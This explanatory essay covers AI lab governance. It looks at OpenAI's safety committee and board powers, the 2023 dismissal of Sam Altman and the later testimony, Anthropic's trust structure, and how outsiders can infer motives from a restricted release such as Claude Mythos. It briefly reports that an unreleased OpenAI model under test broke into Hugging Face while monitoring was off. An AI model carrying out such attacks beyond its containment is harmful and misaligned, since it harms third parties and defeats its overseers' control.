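# Why the public cannot tell whether an AI lab's governance decisions are about safety

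## Who makes the decisions at an AI lab, and what counts as a safety reason?

The few companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called labs. Sometimes a lab finishes a model (a trained system like those that run chatbots) but doesn't release it to the general public. The lab's leaders cite the harm the model could do. Some observers believe them, while others suspect the lab has too few computers to serve the model to millions of customers. Anthropic's restricted release of its model Claude Mythos in 2026 started this kind of argument.

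A governance decision is a choice by a lab's board or leadership about who runs the lab, what it trains or releases, who may test its models, or which safety rules it must follow. Examples include withholding a model, pausing training, refusing outside testers, and dismissing an executive, as OpenAI's board did when it removed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. Labs also revise their safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what it does when it finds them.

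OpenAI announced two such decisions on one day in August 2026. The company had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, and it was rewriting its safety framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two things prompted the announcement. OpenAI's forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the level of hacking ability that the framework labels "Critical", and an unreleased model under test had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, posted on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating and tied it to stronger safeguards.

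Decisions about outside testers get less attention. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to working with independent evaluators only if it judges that a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". The passage contains no promise to explain a refusal. By November 2026 OpenAI had gone further for some organisations, though it still decided whom to admit. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as embedded assessors, meaning outside evaluators with employee-like access inside the lab and some right to publish.

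### Who holds which power at OpenAI

OpenAI started as a nonprofit, but in October 2025 it turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls that company but owns only 26% of it, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

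The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change and attached conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the board can also remove them. The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board, not the company's. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend every meeting of the company's board and receives whatever information its directors regularly get. A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require precautions "up to and including halting the release of models", even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

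Ordinary release decisions start much lower down. Under the Preparedness Framework, staff test a model and compile the results for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders. The group judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the planned safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation. "OpenAI Leadership" approves or rejects the recommendation, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. Stokel-Walker reports that in practice "leadership" means the chief executive, Altman, or someone designated in his place.

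The committee can stop a release that Altman favours, but nothing in the memorandum lets it order a release that he declines. So when OpenAI holds a model back, outsiders cannot tell whether Altman decided against releasing it, the committee formally halted it, or the committee asked a question that nobody has answered yet.

Kolter testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay. He said that on many other occasions, its requests for information or more data before a final review had ended up delaying the model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, quotes this testimony and considers it encouraging, but notes that nobody outside knows when or why the delays happened.

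Observers disagree about how independent the committee can be. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor whom LAist interviewed, read the deal's terms as envisioning a "pretty active role" for it. Looking at the practice almost a year later, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had its own staff for overseeing the company, and found that every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) had set a one-year deadline for the Foundation to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who were not on the company's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, appears to have become the second in September 2026, when he joined the Foundation's board with only a non-voting observer's seat at the company. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit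 law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, considers the settlement stronger than earlier proposals but worries about directors who serve on both boards: "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

Lines of authority are newer for training than for release. The Preparedness Framework already calls for OpenAI to halt further development of a model with Critical abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) adds that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Several senior people should review that documentation, and each should be able to veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) lists a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. OpenAI presented these as early guidelines that it expects to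 revise. If OpenAI keeps them, any one of these people could pause training for reasons that the others do not share.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but no charity controls it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, describes two special shareholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and removes a majority of the directors (four of seven, by Stokel-Walker's count). The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Public investors, who could buy shares from 19 November 2026, therefore cannot outvote the founders on those matters.

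If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their share, it is split in the same proportions as the public's votes, as Lichtenberg explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The founders' share ends once their joint holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the Trust's share has no end date. In October 2026 the Trust had one empty seat and four members: Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

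Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the same prospectus that the founders will largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay, because they and the employees can together overrule the Trust. The Trust also seems to Mowshowitz to be a body for good corporate governance in general, with no special competence in AI safety. Fontaine's and Stubbs's backgrounds in security might count against that last point, though national security is a different subject from the behaviour of AI models.

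None of this settles who decides whether to release a particular model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for leaving such questions to the board. A board majority chosen by the Trust could presumably replace a chief executive whose releases it thought reckless, but that would be slower and less targeted than having a committee with the express power to stop a launch.

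Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) classes as a traditional for-profit corporation. Its mission, to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", is as public-spirited as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, but it has no counterpart to OpenAI's Foundation or Anthropic's Trust. Its decisions are made within an ordinary corporate hierarchy, under a board that answers to Alphabet's shareholders.

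Lévesque doubts that the differences matter much, arguing that all three companies end up choosing money over their missions when the two conflict. That may be right as a general pattern, but it does not identify the reason for any single decision. A company that usually follows its commercial interest could still hold back a model because its leaders were afraid of it.

### Stated reasons and decisive reasons

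A stated reason is one that a lab gives publicly for a decision. A decisive reason is one without which the lab would have decided differently. People who argue over the "real" reason for something usually mean the decisive one and assume that it exists.

A decision may not have a single decisive reason. Suppose a family cancels a weekend at the coast because the car has broken down, a storm is coming, and the youngest child has a fever. Any one of these would have kept them at home. They tell their friends they stayed in because of the storm, which is true, since the storm was a sufficient reason. But it wasn't decisive, because they would have stayed at home without it. The same goes for the car and the fever, so a neighbour who insists that it was "really" the car is mistaken. Now suppose the car works, the fever is slight, and the forecast is only for rain. The parents would have put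 up with either the fever or the rain but not both, so both are decisive.

The leaders of the lab with the unreleased model may think it too dangerous for general release and also know that they lack the computers to serve it. If either consideration was enough to stop the release, then "we held it back because it is dangerous" is honest, yet they would have held the model back even if it had been harmless. If they would have accepted the danger with ample computers, and would have found more computers for a safe model, then both reasons were decisive and an announcement that mentions only one is incomplete. A stated reason can also have played no part in the decision.

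In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to publish, for major deployments, its reasoning and any other context about the model "that was decisive in the decision to deploy", with redactions where necessary to protect intellectual property or safety. The promise covers decisions to release a model, but not decisions to withhold one or to dismiss an executive.

### Two senses of "safety reason"

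The word "safety" also causes confusion because people use it for two kinds of concern. In the narrow sense, a safety reason is a concern about harm from a particular model or practice. For example, OpenAI argued for extra safeguards on Astra because it believed that the model, with the right tools, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

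In the broad sense, a safety reason is a concern about whether the people who oversee the lab can trust what they are told and can stop the lab. For example, a director might have no complaint about any existing model but conclude that the executives' reports to the board are unreliable, so the board would learn about a dangerous model too late. A director who acts on that conclusion is acting for safety only in the broad sense.

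The question "Was it about safety?" can then have two correct answers. Kolter described delays in which his committee asked for more data before a final review. The committee could ask for missing results without anyone believing that the model was dangerous, so the delays may well not have been about safety in the narrow sense. They were about safety in the broad sense if the committee was unwilling to approve a model it could not properly assess. According to the independent review of Altman's dismissal, the cause was a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety. By that account, the dismissal was not about safety in the narrow sense, but it may have been in the broad sense.

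The Hugging Face breach raised both kinds of concern at once. A model had carried out a real attack, and OpenAI's monitoring was not running on it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. Not For Private Gain adds that the public does not know whether anyone had told the Safety and Security Committee about earlier containment failures, and that OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible for the breach. During that week, managers could not have told the committee that the models were responsible.

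The broad sense of "safety reason" may cover too much. Every company has quarrels about candour, and if any loss of trust in an executive counts as a safety matter at an AI lab, then almost any dismissal does. A false expense claim would qualify only if it gave the board grounds to doubt the executive's reports on the lab's work, and people will disagree about when a small lie does that. But without the broad sense, there would be no name for the worry that the people who can halt a release might not hear about a reason to do so. If they are using different senses of the term, a spokesperson can truthfully deny that a decision concerned safety while a former director truthfully insists that it did.

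At OpenAI, whether a decision counts as a safety decision has legal consequences. The committee's approval right and the directors' duty to consider only the mission both apply to the company's actions "relating to safety and security". Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets that phrase. The contract that would clarify it is not public either, so an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI would need the committee's consent to, for example, replace a head of safety or turn away an outside tester.

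## Why was Sam Altman fired, and how did the public learn what it knows?

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023 and agreed to take him back the following Tuesday. The dismissal is probably the best documented governance decision any AI lab has made. An outside law firm reviewed it, and journalists reported on it for years. Most of the people involved later answered questions under oath, but they still disagree about why it happened.

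OpenAI's nonprofit board then had six members. Four voted Altman out: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a co-founder; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who lost his board seat the same day and quit in protest. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

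Staff objected, Microsoft (OpenAI's main investor) intervened, and executives told the directors that the company would not survive without Altman. Sutskever changed his mind and signed a letter supporting Altman's return. Under the settlement D'Angelo kept his seat, while Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up theirs. Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board.

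The table shows when the main facts came out, counting from the day of the firing.

| Date | Channel | What it added | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2023 | Company statement | The board's charge that Altman was "not consistently candid" | None |
| 18 November 2023 | Leaked staff memo | A denial that safety or finances were the cause | 1 day |
| 8 March 2024 | Company summary of a law firm's review | A loss of trust; conduct that "did not mandate removal" | 16 weeks |
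| May 2024 | Podcast interview | Toner's examples, including wrong information about safety processes | 6 months |
| March 2025 | Newspaper article | Sutskever's long wait for a board that might replace Altman | 16 months |
| October 2025 | Sworn deposition | The length and wording of Sutskever's memo, and Murati's part in it | 22 months |
| April 2026 | Magazine investigation | More of the memos, and interviews with over 100 people | 28 months |
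| May 2026 | Trial testimony | Murati's first-hand account of what Altman told her about a safety review | 29 months |

### The first few days

In its public post, the board wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board in doing its job. It gave no examples. The next day, in a memo to staff that leaked almost at once, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap wrote that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He called it a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board.

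The directors' post and Lightcap's memo can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Lightcap denied that anything was wrong with OpenAI's safety practices, while the directors had complained about the information they received. A reader who believed both could have concluded that Altman had misled the board, but would not have known what he had misled it about.

People much closer to the company learned little more than the public did. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified two and a half years later that he "never got clarity" about the alleged lack of candour. He called the directors' handling of the dismissal "amateur city", as *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* recounts. The directors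 may have had legal reasons to keep quiet. But Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet*, written soon after Altman's return, was probably right that "their silence doomed them", because staff and investors had to choose between a successful chief executive and an accusation without details.

### The WilmerHale review

The settlement included an independent investigation. Taylor and Summers interviewed several law firms and chose two lawyers from WilmerHale, Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023). The lawyers started on 8 December 2023. On 8 March 2024, OpenAI announced that they had finished, after reviewing more than 30,000 documents and holding dozens of interviews with former directors, executives, advisers and others. The published summary has six short paragraphs, only two of which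 contain findings.

The lawyers found that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board led to his dismissal. They also found that the board's post of 17 November had "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". They said the decision did not arise from concerns about "product safety or security, the pace of development", the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. They criticised the directors for moving fast, without holding a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

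When the lawyers endorsed the November post, they confirmed that the directors had acted because they thought Altman wasn't candid, but the summary contains no finding on whether the directors were right. The phrase "did not mandate removal" doesn't help much, since a board can have good grounds for dismissing someone without being obliged to do it. The phrase is consistent with Altman having misled the board badly or not at all.

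The list of excluded causes covers what OpenAI told investors, customers and business partners, but not what Altman told the board. If he had given the directors a false account of a safety review, the lawyers could have treated that as a matter of trust and still written, accurately by their own definitions, that "product safety" was not the cause. Fortune (2024) noted on the day of the announcement that OpenAI had not explained what caused the loss of trust or how it led to his dismissal.

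WilmerHale reportedly never wrote a full report. OpenAI's announcement is consistent with this, since it mentions several briefings for the special committee of directors in charge of the review but no report. A new director, or anyone else who later wanted to check the reasoning, would have had no single document to ask for.

There is a decent case for relying on briefings and a summary instead of a written report. The committee had to decide whether Altman and Brockman should stay, and briefings were enough for that. Dozens of people had talked about Altman, who was by then back in charge, and colleagues might have recognised them from the episodes they described even with the names removed. A written report could also have put attorney-client privilege at risk. The summary did not simply exonerate Altman, since it found that the old board had described its reasons accurately and had been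 entitled to act on them. Toner and McCauley both gave evidence to the review. When a lawyer asked Sutskever in 2025, he said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, though he had been too far removed to judge the investigation itself.

Critics can point out that Altman was already running the company when the lawyers began their investigation, so the committee was in effect deciding whether to reopen a settlement that had just stopped OpenAI from collapsing. *An OA update*, a forum comment from March 2024, predicted that the investigation would exonerate Altman. Its writer suspected that the scope had been narrow from the beginning, but this remains unconfirmed, and the writer also regarded Taylor and Summers as neutral arbitrators who could have put whatever they liked into the findings.

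The need to protect witnesses justifies leaving out names, episodes and messages, but it doesn't explain why the committee left out the lawyers' view on whether Altman had misled the board. The committee could have given that view in one sentence without identifying anyone. Perhaps the lawyers never reached a view, or perhaps the committee thought it legally dangerous to publish one. What OpenAI has published is consistent with either explanation.

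### Toner's examples and the board's reply

Toner gave the public its first substantial examples from a director in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented events, and in some cases lied outright to the board. By her account, the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. Altman had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. On several occasions he gave them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" to know how well those processes worked. After Toner published a paper he disliked, he lied to other directors to try to get her off the board. She said each incident had an innocent-sounding explanation, but together they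 left the four directors unable to believe what he told them.

Taylor and Summers rejected these claims in *The Economist*. They wrote that ChatGPT had started as a research project and ran on a model that had been available for more than eight months. They had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. OpenAI had separately said that it put the fund in Altman's name to get started quickly, and that he had no personal investment in it. He had given up ownership by April 2024.

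The reply weakens the ChatGPT example, because a chief executive who expects a minor launch has less reason to brief the board. The explanation of the fund is less convincing, because it covers why Altman owned the fund, while the complaint was that he hadn't told the directors. Neither addresses the complaint about safety processes. Taylor and Summers also changed the review's meaning when they paraphrased it. They wrote that it had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern "necessitated" replacing Altman, but a concern can contribute to a decision, and even be decisive together with others, without necessitating it.

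Later testimony supported Toner's account of the ChatGPT release, at least on the point that directors were upset. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, quoting Business Insider, reports that Shivon Zilis, a board member at the time, testified that "the entire board raised concern" about the lack of communication. Zilis isn't a neutral witness, because she works for one of Elon Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. Toner's own testimony about how she learned of the release differed from the account in the podcast. She testified that she first heard of it when an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. The two versions are compatible if different directors found out in different ways, but people's accounts of such details tend to change over the years.

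### Sutskever's memos

Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and its main early funder, sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024, alleging that they had betrayed OpenAI's charitable mission. The lawsuit revealed more about the firing than OpenAI had volunteered. On 1 October 2025, lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in a pretrial deposition. His lawyers designated the transcript highly confidential, but it became public soon afterwards.

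Sutskever said that the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him for supporting evidence. He wrote them a memo that began by alleging that Altman had a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He thought Altman should be fired. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid of leaks. He didn't send it to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear."

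Accounts of Sutskever's material give its length as either 52 pages or about 70. The 52-page figure is better supported, because Sutskever agreed under oath that his memo about Altman was that long. The page stamps mentioned in the deposition are consistent with this, since the second page is numbered 529 and the last page the lawyers cited is 570, so the memo had at least 43 pages. The larger figure may include attachments or the similar memo he wrote about Brockman, but the deposition doesn't confirm either explanation.

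Most of the screenshots, perhaps all of them, came from Murati. Sutskever had not checked her information with the people it concerned. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why not, he said it "didn't occur" to him. In the memo's section on safety review, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, another senior executive, thought about sending GPT-4 Turbo to the DSB, an internal safety board that reviewed models before release. Sutskever had never asked Kwon. He didn't know whether the model had gone through the board, or whether Altman had supported or opposed that. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

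This bears out WilmerHale's criticism that the old board acted without a full inquiry. The accusations may still be true, and Sutskever denied that he had learned new facts that changed his view. But his memo relied largely on Murati, so it adds little independent support to her complaints.

Murati's position may also help explain why the directors gave no examples in November 2023. Their best material came from Murati, whom they had just made interim chief executive, and she did not want to tell her team about the part her conversations had played. Murati wanted to see which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind," Toner said in a deposition quoted in Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*.

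The deposition also offered a rare chance to check earlier journalism. In March 2025, Keach Hagey had reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that Sutskever had been waiting until the make-up of the board would allow Altman to be replaced. Sutskever confirmed this. Hagey had also written that Sutskever expected employees to cheer, but he said he had expected them not to feel strongly either way.

### The New Yorker investigation and the trial

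In April 2026 *The New Yorker* published a long investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who had spoken to more than a hundred people with close connections to Altman, and repeatedly to Altman himself. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026), they also drew on memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. In an interview, WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said they had found an accumulation of smaller incidents that convinced Sutskever and others that Altman should not control such a powerful technology. There was "not one smoking gun", he said, although many people in Silicon Valley had assumed that Sutskever must have seen one terrible thing.

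Altman's critics disagreed about what the incidents meant. Some thought he was dangerous because they believed AI might kill everyone. Others saw dysfunctional management that would worry the directors of any large company. Farrow leaned towards a milder view, that Altman was a people-pleaser who told different groups what they wanted to hear and was now facing the consequences.

The trial opened in Oakland, California, a few weeks later. On 6 May the jury watched recorded testimony from Murati, who gave the first-hand account that Sutskever had lacked. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). But she also testified that her complaint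 was "about Sam creating chaos," not about safety.

Altman testified on 12 May and disputed the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*. When Musk's lawyer put it to him that people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, he replied, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Taylor, by then the board's chair, also testified.

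By this time, accounts of the firing were starting to mix what the directors had said publicly with details that emerged later. California Insider wrote that the directors had "at the time" cited Altman's "consistent pattern of lying" and concerns over safety protocols, but they had cited neither in public. The phrase about lying comes from Sutskever's memo, which the public could not read in 2023, and no director publicly discussed the safety processes in any detail until May 2024.

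### Four readings of the same evidence

Many people think the board stopped trusting Altman for reasons that had nothing to do with safety. Lightcap's memo and the WilmerHale summary both support this, but Murati's testimony supports it more strongly. She had supplied the evidence against Altman, had left the company and now ran a competitor, so she had no obvious motive to shield him, yet she said under oath that safety wasn't her complaint. Much of Sutskever's memo also consists of complaints that could come from a badly run executive team at any company. He accused Altman of telling him and Jakub Pachocki, a fellow researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run, and faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting demands that Amodei had made while still at OpenAI. None of the four directors appears to have named a model that they thought too dangerous to build or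 release.

Murati did not vote, but the directors who did described something closer to a safety reason in the broad sense. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that McCauley testified to "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" and connected them with the belief that the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". According to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. On this reading, the WilmerHale summary is correct, because the lawyers excluded only "product safety" as a reason.

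This reading is weakened by the fact that McCauley and Toner gave their fullest explanations after they had lost their seats and much of the public argument, when it suited them to say they had been defending the mission. The November post is some evidence that they did not make this up later. In it, the board said on the day of the firing that Altman's lack of candour had hindered it in carrying out its responsibilities, which at OpenAI included safety.

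A more specific version is that Altman was fired for making false statements about safety reviews. This version has the most concrete evidence: Toner's claim of inaccurate information "on multiple occasions", the section in Sutskever's memo, and Murati's sworn account of what Altman told her. If Murati is right, the WilmerHale summary omitted something that most readers would have wanted to know. But nothing in this evidence suggests that the statements were decisive. They occupied one section of a long memo. Ortutay and O'Brien report that Toner testified that the directors' phrase had been "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause". She listed Altman's honesty, his resistance to oversight, his management practices and his manipulation of board processes. The directors might well have dismissed him even if the GPT-4 Turbo episode had never happened.

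Another view is that the firing was a power struggle. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". In his memo, he complained that Altman was undermining him personally. Toner believed that Altman was trying to push her off the board, and Sutskever admitted that he had at one point supported removing her. He also recalled that, within two days of the firing, the remaining directors discussed a proposal to merge OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. He remembered Toner as the most supportive of it, but did not know which side had approached the other first. The talks ended almost immediately.

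The merger talks came after the vote, so they are weak evidence of why anyone cast it. Waiting for a favourable majority is also ambiguous, since both an ambitious rival and someone who sincerely thought Altman unfit would do it. Sutskever's financial stake is, if anything, evidence against ambition. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that he put his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, and its value depended on the company run by the man he was criticising. Murati's role is less clear. Sutskever testified that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time", but she testified that she had wanted Altman to stay. Both accounts may be true if she was complaining about Altman while Sutskever was planning to remove him, but a reader who favours the power-struggle explanation will doubt that.

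The second and third readings overlap, because a false statement about a safety review is also a failure to be candid with the people doing the oversight. The directors' own words best fit the broad reading, in which the misstatements about safety were part of the case against Altman, but possibly not a necessary part. That conclusion depends heavily on how far one trusts Toner's and McCauley's accounts of their own motives. D'Angelo, the only one of the four who kept his seat, has said much less in public.

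### Why the verdict settled nothing

On 18 May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). It found that he had sued after the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim, had expired. To reach that conclusion, jurors didn't have to decide whether the defendants did anything wrong or which witnesses were lying.

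A verdict on the merits might not have done much to explain the firing either. Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's charitable purpose and its dealings with Microsoft, and his lawyers used the firing mainly to attack Altman's credibility. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had warned them early on, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

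David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert, addressed the GPT-4 Turbo episode before the jury as a question of governance. He was asked about a hypothetical chief executive who released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that none was required. Schizer said no board could accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's lawyer had supplied the facts in the hypothetical and still had to prove them, and the jury never had to decide whether he had.

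## Why does a decision not reveal its own motive?

Few governance decisions lead to sworn testimony. Outsiders usually know only what a lab did and what reason it gave, so they try to infer the motive from the act. This inference is unreliable when the act serves both safety and the lab's commercial interest, because the lab would probably have done the same thing under either motive.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, shows how little an observer can learn in that situation. Suppose a lab restricts access to a new model. An observer is weighing two explanations, that safety was decisive or that a shortage of computers was, and she starts out thinking them equally likely. She reckons that a lab governed by safety would restrict a model like this with probability 0.9, and that a lab governed by its computer shortage would do so with probability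 0.8. After seeing the restriction, her probability for the safety explanation should be

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53.

Suppose there are 200 labs, 100 governed by safety and 100 not, and that 90 of the first group and 80 of the second restrict their models. Of the 170 labs that restrict their models, 90, or 53%, are governed by safety. Seeing a lab restrict its model therefore raises an observer's estimate that the lab is governed by safety only from 50% to 53%.

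Now suppose the lab does something that would hurt it commercially. A lab governed by safety might do this with a probability of 0.6, and a lab governed by commercial interest with a probability of 0.1. The same calculation puts the probability that the lab is governed by safety at 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 0.86. The costly act is less likely than the restriction under both explanations, but it is much better evidence because the ratio between the two probabilities is 6 to 1 instead of 9 to 8. It would take about 15 independent acts of the weaker kind to shift an observer's belief as much as one costly act.

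The table shows what happens to people who start with different opinions.

| Belief in the safety explanation beforehand | After the restriction | After the costly act |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 60% |
| 50% | 53% | 86% |
| 80% | 82% | 96% |

A sceptic who thinks there is a 20% chance that the lab's motive is safety and a believer who thinks there is an 80% chance will be as far apart after seeing the restriction as they were before, and neither has reasoned badly. The probabilities are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones. But the example may explain why people can argue about a lab's motives for months while every new decision seems to confirm what each side already thought.

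### Costly signals and outside rewards

Economists call an act a costly signal if it is harder for those who lack the quality it is meant to show. In Michael Spence's 1973 work on the job market, a degree can show an employer that an applicant is able, even if the applicant learned nothing useful, as long as less able people find the degree harder to get. This difference in difficulty matters more than how hard or expensive the act is. If a lab spends $10 million advertising its caution, a lab indifferent to safety can spend the same. Either lab can also issue a press statement for almost nothing, so economists call such statements cheap talk. A lab that gives up a lead over its competitors is more convincing, because an indifferent lab would have kept the lead.

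Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole's 2006 paper *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* models people who differ in how much they care about doing good and how much they care about money. Observers see how much good each person does, but not how much that person cares about either. If good deeds bring no reward, an unusually generous person must care unusually strongly about doing good. Once there is a reward, the same generosity could come from a love of money.

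In the simplest version of the model, the two traits are unrelated and both follow a bell curve. When someone does more good than average, observers should credit altruism with a share of the difference equal to

A / (A + y²M),

where A is the variance of altruism in the population, M is the variance of people's appetite for money, and y is the size of the reward. If A and M are equal, the share is 100% with no reward, 50% when y is 1, and 20% when y is 2. A reward can even reduce the total amount of good that people do, because those who acted partly for their reputation no longer get as much credit.

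An AI lab that is visibly cautious may gain publicity, goodwill from regulators, and an easier time hiring researchers who worry about AI. So the more the public rewards labs for acting responsibly, the less it can infer about a lab's motives from a responsible act. The rewards may still lead labs to behave better, so this is no reason to withhold them.

In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI declined to give the model's size, hardware or training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Readers could not tell from the omissions which reason mattered more, because a company guarding trade secrets and a company afraid of misuse would have left out much the same details. But Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told *The Verge* that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side".

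### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting security flaws in existing software. It published a 244-page model card, a document describing the model's abilities and test results. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published a model card without making the model commercially available, and that it announced no plans for a commercial release. RTÉ's *Fail Safe* remarked that companies rarely announce that a new product is too good to be safe in customers' hands.

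Anthropic gave model access to members of a programme for defending important software. Its *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The model had already found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, and Anthropic wanted the defenders to have a head start on fixing them.

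Adepu reports in *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* that OpenAI told investors Anthropic was delaying Mythos because it lacked computing capacity. OpenAI is a competitor and not a neutral source, but the *Financial Times* also reported computing capacity as a reason for the limited release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied that it was.

Amodei knew more about the decision than almost anyone, but he also had the most to lose if people believed a shortage of computers explained it. He could honestly deny that explanation even if the lab was short of computers, as long as fear of misuse was enough by itself to stop the release.

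Some observers thought that both causes were real. The restriction fits this view slightly better than it fits either cause alone. Suppose, as above, that the safety problem would have stopped a release with probability 0.9 and the computing problem with probability 0.8, and that the two act independently. A lab with both problems would then restrict the model with probability 1 − (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.98. An observer who began with one-third on each possibility would end with about 37% on both causes, 34% on safety alone and 30% on computing alone.

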